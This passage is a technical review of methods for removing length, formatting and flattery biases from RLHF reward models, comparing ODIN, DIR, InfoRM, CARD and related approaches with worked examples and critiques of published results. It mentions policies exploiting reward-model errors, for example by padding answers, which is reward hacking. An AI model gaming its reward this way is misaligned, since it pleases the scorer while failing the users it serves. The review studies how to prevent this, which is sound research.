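*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does without an adversary. It puts two linear heads on the same hidden state, a quality head with score $r_Q = w_Q \cdot h$ and a length head with score $r_L = w_L \cdot h$. During training, the Bradley-Terry loss uses their sum, $r_Q + r_L$. Two further terms separate the heads:

$$\lambda_1\Big(|\rho(r_Q, \ell)| - \rho(r_L, \ell)\Big) + \lambda_2\,|w_Q \cdot w_L|.$$

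Here $\ell$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over a batch of answers. The correlation term trains the length head to correlate with length and the quality head not to. The orthogonality term pushes the two weight vectors toward a right angle. After training, developers discard the length head and use $r_Q$ alone as the reward for reinforcement learning.

ODIN uses a second head because penalizing a single score for correlating with length would work against the preference loss, which is lower when the score follows length. The length head can fit the preference for longer answers, leaving the quality head to fit the preferences that length does not explain.

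ODIN removes length from the score but not from the hidden state. Training keeps a readable length feature there because the length head needs it, so keeping length out of the score depends entirely on the quality head not using that feature.

Right angles between the heads guarantee little when the features are correlated. The covariance of the two scores is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_Q, r_L) = w_Q^\top \Sigma\, w_L,$$

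where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden state. Orthogonal weights make this zero if all features are uncorrelated and equally variable, but not in general. Suppose that the hidden state has two features, length and thoroughness, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.6 between them. A length head that reads only length and a quality head that reads only thoroughness are exactly orthogonal. Their scores still have a correlation of 0.6.

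With these features, the correlation penalty can bring the correlation between the quality score and length to zero only by changing the score to thoroughness minus 0.6 times length. The two heads are then no longer orthogonal, so the two penalties conflict if the features are fixed. Training can satisfy both by changing the features, for example so that one measures only the part of thoroughness that length doesn't predict. The score is the same either way, and it falls when someone pads an answer without making it more thorough.

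A reward model can also strongly prefer longer answers when its scores have zero correlation with length over a batch, because adding the same constant to the scores of both answers to a prompt doesn't change the preference loss. For example, one prompt might have answers of 100 and 200 tokens that score 1 and 2, and another might have answers of 300 and 400 tokens that score 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation between score and length across these four answers is zero, but the longer answer scores one point higher in both pairs.

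Li and colleagues' objection to linear correlation also applies to ODIN's penalty. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* likewise criticizes some earlier methods because they reduce length bias without working out what form the bias takes.

### DIR's estimator and its training loop

Li and colleagues' own method, DIR, brings back the second network and compares the two answers in a pair directly. Its objective is

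$$\max\; I(\hat{Y}; X) - \lambda\, I(\hat{Y}; b),$$

where $X$ is the prompt with its two answers and $\hat{Y}$ is the reward model's predicted preference. As in InfoRM, a variational lower bound turns the first term into the Bradley-Terry loss. For the second term, Li and colleagues use two inequalities:

$$I(\hat{Y}; b) \le I(H; b) \le I_{\text{CLUB}}(H; b).$$

$H$ stands for the two hidden states. The first inequality is the earlier argument for removing an attribute from the hidden states. The second uses the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in *CLUB* (2020):

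$$I_{\text{CLUB}}(H; b) = \mathbb{E}_{p(H,b)}\big[\log q(b|H)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(H)p(b)}\big[\log q(b|H)\big].$$

A network called the estimator supplies $q$. The first expectation is the average log-probability it gives to each pair's own attribute, and the second is the average it gives to attributes drawn at random from other pairs. If $H$ carries no information about the attribute, the two averages are equal and the bound is zero.

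Predicting an exact token count from a hidden state is difficult, so DIR uses a relative attribute $b$, which is 1 if the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one and 0 otherwise. The estimator is a two-layer classifier that receives the difference of the hidden states, $\Delta h = h_c - h_r$. With a linear score head, this difference contains everything the model uses to rank the pair. It also cancels any constant shared by both answers, which closes the loophole in the two-prompt example. Li and colleagues also tried giving the estimator both hidden states side by side, but using the difference gave slightly better results on most parts of two benchmarks.

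Training alternates within every batch of 128 pairs:

1. The transformer encodes both answers of each pair.
2. The estimator takes one or more steps of ordinary classification training on $\Delta h$ and $b$.
3. The reward model takes one step on the preference loss plus $\lambda$ times the CLUB estimate, using the updated estimator.

The estimator's initial learning rate is $10^{-3}$, 500 times the reward model's $2 \times 10^{-6}$, which helps the estimator keep up with changes in the reward model. The whole procedure took 67 minutes, compared with 50 minutes for an ordinary reward model. To remove length and flattery together, Li and colleagues add a separate estimator and penalty for each.

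The paper's formulas probably contain a misprinted sign. They define the debiasing loss as minus the CLUB estimate, and both the overall objective and the algorithm listing add this loss and minimize the sum, so training would increase the bound. However, the text describes minimizing an upper bound, and the measured length bias fell as $\lambda$ rose.

### When CLUB is a valid bound

For an attribute with two values, the CLUB formula simplifies. Let $z$ be the estimator's log-odds that $b = 1$. Then $\log q(b|\Delta h) = bz - \ln(1 + e^z)$, and the last part cancels between the two expectations. What remains is

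$$I_{\text{CLUB}} = \mathbb{E}[bz] - \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[z] = \mathrm{Cov}(b, z).$$

DIR therefore also penalizes a covariance. Unlike ODIN, it uses a learned, nonlinear function of the hidden states, $z$, which can capture dependence that a correlation with the score would miss.

Using a relative attribute loses some of this generality. Suppose that a reward model prefers answers of medium length, and that lengths are spread evenly around the middle. Which of two answers is longer is then independent of which is closer to the middle. If the hidden state contains only the distance from medium length, even a perfect estimator cannot predict $b$ from $\Delta h$, so the penalty is zero even though the score can depend entirely on length.

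CLUB also gives the transformer a different gradient from gradient reversal. For a pair with $b = 1$, the derivative with respect to $z$ is one minus the share of pairs in which $b = 1$, however confident the estimator is, so the gradient does not shrink as the estimator improves. But the penalty is a covariance, which can be negative. Against a fixed estimator, the transformer can keep lowering the penalty by encoding the attribute in reverse, so DIR depends on frequent estimator updates as much as gradient reversal does.

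Li and colleagues prove the upper bound for the case where $q$ is the true conditional distribution $p(b|\Delta h)$. In practice $q$ is an approximation, and the inequality may fail. Subtracting the mutual information from CLUB gives

$$I_{\text{CLUB}} - I(\Delta h; b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(b)\,\|\,q(b|\Delta h))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(b|\Delta h)\,\|\,q(b|\Delta h))\big].$$

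CLUB is an upper bound exactly when the estimator's predictions are, on average, at least as close to the true conditional probabilities as to the attribute's overall frequency.

For example, suppose that $b$ is 1 in half of the pairs and that $\Delta h$ contains a two-valued signal that matches $b$ 80% of the time. The mutual information is 0.278 bits whatever the estimator does, but the CLUB value depends on how much probability the estimator gives to the value that the signal indicates:

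| Estimator's probability | CLUB value in bits | Upper bound on 0.278? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (signal read in reverse) | −0.60 | No |
| 50% (signal ignored) | 0 | No |
| 60% | 0.18 | No |
| 80% (correct) | 0.60 | Yes |
| 99% | 1.99 | Yes, but above the 1 bit that $b$ contains |

CLUB underestimates the information when the probability is below about 66%. An estimator that ignores the signal returns zero and gives the transformer no useful gradient, so the attribute remains.

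A weak estimator makes removal look more successful than it is. The penalty falls whether the transformer erases the attribute or moves it into a form that a two-layer classifier does not detect. The training loss is the same in both cases, so checking the result requires a newly trained probe.

### The price of full removal

Even with a perfect estimator, removing a feature can make the preference labels harder to predict. Suppose 100 preference pairs are shuffled so that the first answer is longer in 50 of them. If the longer answer wins 70% of the time, the labels favour the first answer in 35 of those 50 pairs and in only 15 of the other 50.

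A prediction that is independent of length must favour the first answer equally often in both groups. Suppose it does so in 25 pairs of each. It then gets at least 10 pairs wrong in the group where the labels favour the first answer 35 times, and at least 10 wrong in the other group, so it can match at most 80 of the 100 labels.

Choosing a number other than 25 does not help. If the prediction favours the first answer with probability $p$ in both groups, its agreement with the labels is at most

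$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.7 - p| + |0.3 - p|\big) \le 0.8.$$

More generally, if the longer answer wins a share $a$ of the pairs, with $a$ at least one half, the accuracy ceiling is $1.5 - a$. For the three datasets of Singhal and colleagues, the ceiling is 94% on WebGPT, 90% on Stack and 87% on RLCD. Real reward models are already less than perfectly accurate, so the ceiling alone does not determine how much accuracy they would lose.

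If the labels are biased, the drop in accuracy may not reflect worse judgments of quality. Suppose quality is unrelated to length, and annotators pick the better answer in 60% of pairs and the longer one, regardless of quality, in the other 40%. The longer answer then wins $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 = 70\%$ of the time, as before. A reward model that judged quality perfectly would match all of the first group of labels and half of the second, disagreeing only where the annotators were wrong. Its accuracy would be 80%, exactly the ceiling.

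If longer answers win because they are better more often, the same 20 pairs are real mistakes by the reward model. Accuracy on held-out labels is identical in the two cases. Telling them apart requires judgements that do not share the annotators' possible bias, or comparisons that deliberately vary length.

### Chosen minus rejected

The 80% ceiling applies to shuffled pairs, but DIR always subtracts the rejected answer's hidden state from the chosen one's, so a correct prediction always favours the first answer. Independence between the prediction and $b$ then means that the reward model is equally accurate whether the chosen answer is the longer or the shorter one. A model that matches every label satisfies this condition, so the ceiling no longer applies. Research on algorithmic fairness makes the same distinction between demographic parity, which is independence from an attribute, and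 equalized odds, which is independence from the attribute given the true label.

The right condition for a reward model depends on how length came to predict the labels. Two situations show this for a model that ranks answers purely by quality. The longer answer wins 70% of the time in both. In the first, from the earlier bottleneck example, the better answer wins 80% of the time, and quality and length are independent given the label. In the second, annotators follow length in 40% of pairs, as described above.

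| How length enters the labels | How often the quality ranking picks the longer answer | Its accuracy when the chosen answer is longer | Its accuracy when the chosen answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length accompanies quality | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| Annotators follow length in 40% of pairs | 50% | 71% | 100% |

When longer answers tend to be better, ranking purely by quality meets the condition that DIR's arrangement imposes but fails the one for shuffled pairs. When annotators instead favour length itself, that ranking meets the shuffled-pair condition and fails DIR's. DIR's condition, equal accuracy, would then require the model to favour longer answers somewhat. If the model had only quality and length to use, and equal accuracy were strictly enforced, it would have to pick the worse answer in 22% of the pairs where the worse answer is longer. DIR's penalty could thus preserve part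 of a bias from careless annotation. Choosing between the two arrangements therefore requires information that the labels don't contain.

### Independence and invariance

Both conditions are statistical because they describe how scores and lengths vary together in some collection of answers. Causal invariance instead requires that an answer's score stay the same when only its length changes.

A score can be invariant to length without being independent of it. Padding has no effect on the pure quality ranking in the table's first row, yet that ranking places the longer answer higher 62% of the time because better answers tend to be longer.

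A score can also be independent of length without being invariant to it, because it can achieve independence by penalizing length. Suppose the same ranking must pick the longer answer in exactly half of all pairs. The better answer is the longer one in 62 of every 100 pairs, so the ranking must switch to the worse, shorter answer in 12 of those 62, and its accuracy drops from 80% to 70%. When the better answer is shorter, this modified ranking always picks it. If that answer is then padded until it is the longer of the two, its chance of winning falls from 100% to 81%.

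This difference affects the policy during reinforcement learning. If the score is invariant to length, the policy gains nothing from padding or trimming alone, but under the modified ranking it gains by writing shorter answers of equal quality. Independence in the training data does not prevent this, because the policy's answers soon follow a different distribution. The preference for brevity that Fein and colleagues found in newer reward models could arise this way, although there is no sign that those models' developers used adversarial losses.

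Published tests do not always separate the two properties. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's representation into causal and non-causal parts. As evidence, it groups chosen answers to mathematical problems by length and shows that the average score hardly differs between groups (standard deviation 0.03). This test measures the statistical association between length and score. A reward model that penalized padding just enough to offset the higher quality of long answers would produce the same result.

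Training for invariance requires pairs that differ in the unwanted attribute but in nothing that matters. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) creates such pairs by attaching two answers from one query to an unrelated query and labelling them a tie. Neither answer is now relevant, so differences in length or bullet points should not affect the score. Penalizing the reward model for preferring one answer therefore directly penalizes its response to style. This invariance may not carry over fully to relevant answers, where the model could still reward the same features.

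Changing only the length of an answer is hard, because extra words add content, repeat it or dilute it, and each of these may affect quality. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses answers rewritten to be longer or shorter to find the direction in a learned representation that means "longer". Rewriting also leaves its own traces, so the method includes a separate term for changes common to all controlled rewrites, to avoid mistaking these traces for length. In natural pairs, the preferred answer may be both longer and more confident than the rejected one, so a loss that targets length can also remove confidence.

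## Controlled training experiments: bias, accuracy and behaviour after reinforcement learning

The InfoRM and DIR papers both trained reward models on preference data and then trained policies against them, but their results for InfoRM disagree. In the InfoRM paper, policies trained with InfoRM won far more comparisons than they lost. When the DIR paper repeated the test, the policy performed about as well after training as before.

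### InfoRM with a simulated judge

Miao and colleagues began with a simulation like that of Gao and colleagues. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxy reward models between 70 million and 1.4 billion. The SFT model wrote two answers to each of 20,000 instructions, and the gold model ranked them. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They then trained the policy on another 20,000 instructions with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

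With a standard proxy of 1.4 billion parameters, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising, and training became much less stable when some labels were flipped. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, with or without flipped labels. Switching to InfoRM raised the final gold score more than enlarging the standard proxy did. The researchers also ran PPO on prompts from Flan, a different collection of instructions, where the standard model's gold score dropped sharply and InfoRM's held roughly steady.

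For the standard model, raising the KL penalty coefficient to 0.001 made training steadier and improved the gold score, but larger coefficients lowered the final result. InfoRM outperformed the standard model at every setting the researchers compared.

The flipped labels test resistance to noise rather than bias. Random errors are unrelated to length or flattery, so a reward model can fit them only by memorizing individual pairs. Flipping also weakens every real signal in the data. A feature that agrees with 80% of the gold labels agrees with only $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 65\%$ of the labels after a quarter are flipped. The $\beta$ at which an ideal bottleneck drops that feature, given by the earlier formula $(2p-1)^2$, falls from 0.36 to 0.09. Noise therefore makes the bottleneck discard good and bad features more readily.

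### Comparisons judged by GPT-4

For experiments on human preference data, Miao and colleagues used Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, as both the SFT model and the starting point for the reward model. They trained the reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and ran a separate experiment on summaries of Reddit posts. They then used GPT-4 to compare the answers of two policies, presenting each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the InfoRM policy won and lost; the rest were ties.

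| Opponent | Helpful | Harmless | AlpacaFarm instructions | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 57.0 / 16.0 | 57.1 / 16.6 | 48.9 / 20.2 | 73.1 / 9.5 |
| Standard reward model | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 | 70.4 / 11.6 |
| Standard with KL penalty | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 | 68.6 / 9.8 |
| Ensemble of reward models | 43.1 / 23.8 | 49.3 / 15.9 | 37.3 / 24.9 | 61.4 / 10.5 |
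| Weight-averaged reward models | 41.1 / 25.5 | 49.3 / 12.2 | 30.3 / 29.2 | 63.1 / 18.3 |

The standard reward model without a KL penalty is a weak baseline, because nothing keeps its policy close to the SFT model and PPO can exploit errors in the reward score. On the helpfulness prompts, the InfoRM policy lost to this baseline in 12.0% of comparisons and to the SFT model in 16.0%, so reinforcement learning with the standard reward model may not have improved on the SFT model's answers. Few developers would train without a KL penalty, and the policy trained with one is a fairer comparison. InfoRM's lead over that policy is smaller but still clear, with 49.0% wins and 19.5% losses. InfoRM has no lead over weight-averaged reward models on AlpacaFarm, whose instructions come from outside the training data.

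The researchers tuned these baselines by trying KL coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.1 and three learning rates, and they reported the settings that performed best against InfoRM. Had they reported a coefficient of 0.1 instead, InfoRM would have won 62.0% of the helpfulness comparisons and lost 11.2%. However, they used GPT-4's win rates to choose InfoRM's $\beta$ and latent size, and GPT-4 also judged the final comparisons.

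A judge's bias towards long answers is unlikely to explain InfoRM's wins over the standard model, because InfoRM's policies wrote shorter answers. Other biases might explain them, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's judgments depend on the wording of the prompt. They also report that InfoRM reduced needless refusals of harmless requests, but they support this with selected examples and give no rate.

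The gains in accuracy on preference labels were smaller. On held-out pairs from the training sources, InfoRM scored 73.72% against the standard model's 73.62% for helpfulness, and 72.65% against 72.26% for harmlessness. On two datasets from elsewhere, InfoRM was ahead by 1.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 6.2 points (46.87% against 40.63%) on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. We would expect this pattern if the bottleneck mainly discards features that predict labels only in familiar data, but the results don't show which features those are.

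The bottleneck also worked well with other methods. An ensemble of InfoRM models beat an ordinary ensemble by 48.7% to 15.6% on the helpfulness prompts. In their 2025 extension, Miao and colleagues added a penalty on latent distance during reinforcement learning. The penalty restrains the policy without changing how the reward model is trained.

### DIR's re-run of InfoRM

Li and colleagues trained InfoRM, DIR and several other reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection. They ran PPO with each reward model for one epoch on 20,000 general instructions, then tested the resulting policies on nine benchmarks of mathematics, reading, coding and general knowledge. The first column below gives the published averages. The second excludes TriviaQA, a trivia test, and averages the other eight scores.

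| Policy trained with | All nine benchmarks | Without TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.83 | 66.6 |
| Standard reward model | 63.31 | 65.1 |
| ALBM (penalizes correlation with length) | 63.92 | 65.4 |
| InfoRM | 62.80 | 66.8 |
| DIR | 66.20 | 67.5 |

On the published averages, DIR gains 3.4 points over the starting model and InfoRM gains nothing. But about three quarters of DIR's gain comes from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. A policy is unlikely to learn that much trivia from 20,000 general instructions, so the training probably changed how it presented its answers. Removing length bias was not necessary for this increase, because in another experiment in the same paper, ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, raised the same starting model to 55.1% without debiasing. Excluding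 TriviaQA, DIR gains 0.9 points over the starting model, and InfoRM scores higher than the standard reward model.

DIR's gain was more evenly spread for a second policy, a Llama-3 model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The model's average score rose from 55.68 to 59.25 with DIR and fell to 55.34 with InfoRM. DIR's largest improvements were in finding errors in mathematical reasoning (4.5% to 13.8%) and following explicit instructions (44.9% to 52.3%).

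The re-run included preference tests, which InfoRM's developers had also used, so the focus of the other benchmarks on knowledge and reasoning may not be the only reason InfoRM failed here. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions with an AI judge, the InfoRM policies had win rates of 51.9% and 46.9% against their two starting models, while the DIR policies had 56.9% and 56.3%. With only 160 answers per policy, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points. DIR's advantage over its starting models is therefore suggestive, and InfoRM's results are indistinguishable from no change.

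Several other differences could account for the disagreement:

- Vicuna-7B had received no preference training before InfoRM's original experiments, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been through both DPO and reinforcement learning, which left less to improve.
- The Skywork pairs contain less of the usual length signal. Chosen examples average 623 tokens, prompt included, and rejected ones 707, so longer answers did not win on average.
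- Li and colleagues updated the policy through LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights. This limits how far the policy can move in one epoch, and with it the damage a bad reward model can do.
- They report a search over DIR's $\lambda$ but none over InfoRM's $\beta$ or latent size, both of which affected performance in the original experiments.

The last of these is a common weakness in such comparisons, because researchers usually know their own method best and spend the most effort on it. The re-run is good evidence that InfoRM's benefits do not carry over automatically to a newer model and dataset, but weaker evidence about what a tuned InfoRM would have achieved.

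DIR's policies also did well on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. The policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 54.3% of comparisons with its starting model, and its answers averaged 679 tokens against 754. The judge's instructions asked for concise answers, so these two results are not fully independent. On AlpacaEval, DIR won 31.3% of comparisons with a version of GPT-4, but 19.7% after a statistical correction for length. InfoRM's rates were 25.2% and 11.0%. DIR had the highest corrected rate of the five reward models tested, though the size of the correction suggests that its policy still won some comparisons because its answers were longer.

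Li and colleagues also added DIR's penalty directly to the DPO loss. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the benchmark average rose from 64.86 with plain DPO to 65.95. For the policy without earlier preference training, the paper reports a rise from 53.28 to 60.12. But the nine scores it lists for training with the penalty average 56.34, which makes the gain 3.1 points instead of 6.8.

### How much length bias remains

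Li and colleagues tested DIR directly for length bias on RM-Bench, a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers in different styles. The correlation between score and length was 0.533 for a standard reward model and 0.468 for DIR, the lowest of the methods they compared. Most of the correlation therefore remained after training to reduce it. By the squared correlations, a linear relationship with length accounts for 28% of the variation in the standard model's scores and 22% in DIR's.

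The remaining correlation may exaggerate the bias because it pools answers to different prompts, while DIR's penalty depends only on the difference between two answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens that both score 1, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens that both score 2. The reward model never gives the longer answer to the same prompt a higher score, yet the correlation across all four answers is 0.89. Pooling can also hide a bias, as in the earlier example where the correlation was zero although the model always scored the longer answer higher.

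This matters especially for ODIN, whose training loss penalizes the correlation between score and length. Chen and colleagues reported that ODIN almost eliminated this correlation, which shows that the optimization worked but is weaker evidence of how the model ranks padded answers. They also proposed a more informative test of the policy, which varies the training settings and compares methods by the judge's score they achieve at each answer length. Li and colleagues did not include ODIN in their experiments. Their most similar length baseline is ALBM, which also penalizes linear correlation. On Arena-Hard, the policy trained with ALBM wrote 722 tokens per answer, compared with 679 for DIR.

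The hard subset of RM-Bench, where the incorrect answer is longer and better formatted than the correct one, is a better measure. With $\lambda = 1$, DIR's accuracy was below 48% on this subset, against 88.9% on the easy subset. A reward model unaffected by style should do about equally well on both. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 increased hard accuracy to 64.4% and lowered easy accuracy to 74.9%, which closed most of the gap. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 69.35% to 70.18%.

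Li and colleagues nevertheless chose $\lambda = 1$ for their main experiments. Of the seven values they tried, from 0.1 to 10, it gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench, another benchmark of preference pairs. At 0.1 the model behaved much like a standard one, and at 10 the length correlation was lowest but accuracy on RewardBench dropped considerably. The best strength of removal therefore differs between the two benchmarks, and which is the better choice depends on whether RewardBench's preferred answers are longer because they are better. Tuning on a benchmark where length helps a model do well will preserve length bias.

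### Planted formatting and flattery

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by planting a bias themselves. For the formatting test, Li and colleagues took 71,600 preference pairs and added pairs in which the two answers had identical wording but only one used bold type or a list. They always labelled the formatted version as better. The bold pairs made up 0.7% of the data (roughly 500 examples) and the list pairs 1.4% (roughly 1,000).

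These few examples gave a standard reward model a strong preference for bold text and lists. It chose the bold version of otherwise identical answers 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%. With DIR, the rates were 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the 50% expected with no preference. Format decoupling, an earlier method that penalizes linear correlation as ODIN does, gave 50.5% and 53.0%. DIR's more flexible estimator seems to have added little for an attribute that is either present or absent.

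DIR scored 93.0% on one of the four RewardBench subsets, compared with 98.3% for the standard model, but gained between 6 and 9 points on the other three. Format decoupling scored 97.2% on the first subset and was nearly neutral about formatting, so removing the bias did not require DIR's loss of accuracy. A model trained without the planted pairs did worse than the standard model on all four subsets, by as much as 7.6 points. Li and colleagues take this to mean that filtering discards useful information, but the planted pairs differed only in formatting and their labels were wrong by design, so it is unclear what useful information they contained. Variation between training runs may explain part of these differences.

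To study flattery, the researchers inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right." into some answers in another preference dataset. They varied the share of the data they contaminated (20%, 40% or 80%) and how often they put the phrase in the chosen answer (30%, 50% or 70%). They compared accuracy on ordinary pairs with accuracy on pairs where the phrase appeared in the rejected answer. The table shows both accuracies, in that order, for 80% contamination.

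| Phrase on the chosen answer | Standard | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 82.3 → 90.7 | 89.5 → 91.9 | 88.0 → 92.2 |
| 50% of the time | 86.3 → 85.3 | 86.3 → 87.5 | 86.2 → 90.3 |
| 70% of the time | 86.4 → 79.7 | 86.4 → 84.0 | 87.2 → 86.2 |

In the bottom row, the standard model learned to reward the phrase and lost 6.7 points when the phrase appeared in the worse answer, while DIR lost 1.0. DIR had the highest accuracy on the flattering pairs in eight of the nine combinations of settings, and Li and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust of the three.

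A reward model can be accurate on these pairs without being indifferent to flattery. When the phrase was usually on the rejected answer, as in the top row, the standard model learned to score answers with the phrase lower, and its accuracy rose by 8.4 points because the test always put the phrase on the worse answer. If training had removed the phrase's influence, a reward model would be equally accurate on both kinds of pair. InfoRM came closest to this, with an average gap of 1.7 points between its two accuracies over the nine combinations, compared with 3.0 for DIR and 3.5 for the standard model. DIR's largest gap, 6.5 points, came at 40% contamination with the phrase mostly on rejected answers, where the standard model's gap was 2.9.

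Small gaps may be noise. The published overall accuracies look like averages weighted by the contamination rate, which suggests that the ordinary and flattering pairs come from different questions. A cleaner test would score the same pair with the phrase on neither answer, on the better one and on the worse one. This would reveal whether a model marks answers down for containing the phrase, an error that the published test counts as a success.

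Planted biases are useful because researchers know the right answer. Bold type does not improve the content of identical wording, so a reward model should prefer the bold version 50% of the time. Planted biases are also easy to remove because they are unrelated to quality. A method that erases an artificial phrase without losing useful information may still lose some when it targets a natural feature such as length. In DIR's experiments, the planted formatting preference almost vanished, while seven eighths of the natural length correlation remained.

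### Removing two biases at once

Li and colleagues tested DIR's combined penalties for length and flattery on the flattery data, with the phrase on the chosen answer 70% of the time. At 40% contamination, the results were:

| Penalty | Length correlation | Accuracy on flattering pairs | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.481 | 82.6 | 67.3 |
| Length only | 0.424 | not reported | 68.4 |
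| Flattery only | not reported | 88.6 | not reported |
| Both | 0.445 | 84.4 | 70.0 |

DIR reduced each bias less when training also targeted the other. With both penalties, it kept about two thirds of the reduction in length correlation and less than a third of the gain on flattering pairs that it achieved with a single penalty. At 80% contamination, it kept about three quarters of the first and four fifths of the second. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench was highest with both penalties in both settings. Li and colleagues describe this as a controlled trade-off. It is unclear how the method would scale to more attributes, since each one needs labels, an estimator and a weight, and may weaken the removal of the others.

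### Separating the latent code into parts

Two further designs build the separation into the latent variables. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, divide the latent code into a part that may depend on a named attribute and a part that should be independent of it. Their method, CARD, first trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a text into a random code and then reconstructs the text from it. The encoder builds on the language model BERT and the decoder on GPT-2. A penalty pushes the second part of the code toward statistical independence from the attribute. The researchers then freeze the autoencoder and train a small reward network on the independent part alone.

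CARD comes with a theorem for texts that arise from such a two-part code. If the attribute changes the first part's distribution strongly enough, a model that matches the data recovers the second part up to a reversible transformation. This guarantee depends on defining bias-free information as whatever is independent of the attribute. When thorough answers tend to be long, thoroughness is not independent of length, so the theorem does not guarantee that the second part preserves it.

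A second theorem uses several annotators instead of a named attribute. It assumes that all of them care about every legitimate feature and that no spurious feature influences all of them. Their disagreements can then reveal which features matter to only some of them. A preference for long answers would count as legitimate if every annotator shared it.

Ng and colleagues tested CARD on small planted biases, without reinforcement learning. In one test, correct answers came with a flattering phrase during training, and the researchers then weakened that association to different degrees. CARD's lowest accuracy across these conditions was 63%, against 47% for a reward model on ordinary BERT features. In a test on shoe reviews, positive reviews mentioned colour and negative reviews mentioned size during training, and the researchers later reversed the association. The lowest accuracies were 60%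 for CARD and 31% for the ordinary model, while random scores gave 49%.

In an ablation on the shoe reviews, a reward model that used both parts of CARD's code, including the spurious part, already had a lowest accuracy of 55%. Most of the rise from 31% to 60% therefore came with the autoencoder's code, not with the separation. The separation had a larger effect on a measure of reliance on the planted concept, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15. An accuracy of 60% is only modestly above chance on a two-way sentiment task, so these results support the principle behind CARD more than its use as a practical reward model.

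Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, name no attribute. Their reward is a sum over latent factors,

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k \Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\; \Phi_k \ge 0,$$

where $\theta_k$ says how strongly one answer activates factor $k$, and $\Phi_k$ is the weight of that factor for all answers. Both are random quantities with priors that favour values near zero, and training penalizes their KL divergence from those priors, much as InfoRM penalizes its code. Each answer should then activate few factors, and factors of little general use should receive almost no weight. Since nothing in the sum can be negative, a flaw can lower the score only by reducing the activation of some favourable factor.

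Without any length penalty, this model's scores had a correlation of 0.123 with length on RM-Bench's hard subset, compared with 0.488 for a standard model built from the same 2-billion-parameter network. DIR's figure of 0.468 isn't directly comparable because it comes from a different model, dataset and selection of answers. The drop from 0.488 to 0.123 also overstates the improvement. The worse answers in the hard subset are the longer ones, so a score that tracked quality should have a negative correlation with length. The published averages imply that the new model ranked only about 36% of these pairs correctly, against 33.6% for the standard model, so it still preferred the longer, better-formatted wrong answer in most cases.

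Duan and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averages 74.98 across benchmarks after PPO, 12.15 points above the starting model. That average leaves out ProcessBench, a difficult test on which the starting model scored 25.4%, but the starting model's average includes it. On the eight benchmarks common to both, the gain is 7.5 points, and about two thirds of it comes from TriviaQA. For the policy without earlier preference training, the gain on shared benchmarks is 0.2 points instead of 6.57. The baseline scores, including InfoRM's, match those of Li and colleagues almost exactly, and the two papers share an author, so these scores are not a second test of InfoRM in reinforcement learning.

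Duan and colleagues had two experts compare 50 pairs of answers from Arena-Hard without knowing which policy had written which answer. The trained policy won 51% of their judgements and lost 31%, while GPT-4.1 gave it 50% wins and 22% losses on the benchmark. Both the experts and GPT-4.1 favoured the trained policy, though the experts did so by a smaller margin. The experts also differed widely from each other, with one recording losses in 42% of pairs and the other in 20%.

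### Preserving features instead of compressing them

Compression methods are based on the assumption that a reward model generalizes badly because its hidden state retains too much information. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang and colleagues (2024) have nearly the opposite concern, that preference training damages general language features the pretrained model already had. Their method, GRM, keeps the original prediction layer alongside the new score head and adds text-generation losses during training, so the hidden state must support both scoring answers and producing text.

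Duan and colleagues compared GRM with InfoRM and their own model. The table gives accuracy after training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a mixture of preference datasets. The first column reports accuracy on held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback, and the others on pairs from other sources.

| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
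|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| GRM (variant trained on chosen answers) | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| InfoRM | 71.6 | 83.9 | 71.4 | 71.2 |
| Bayesian non-negative | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 72.5 |

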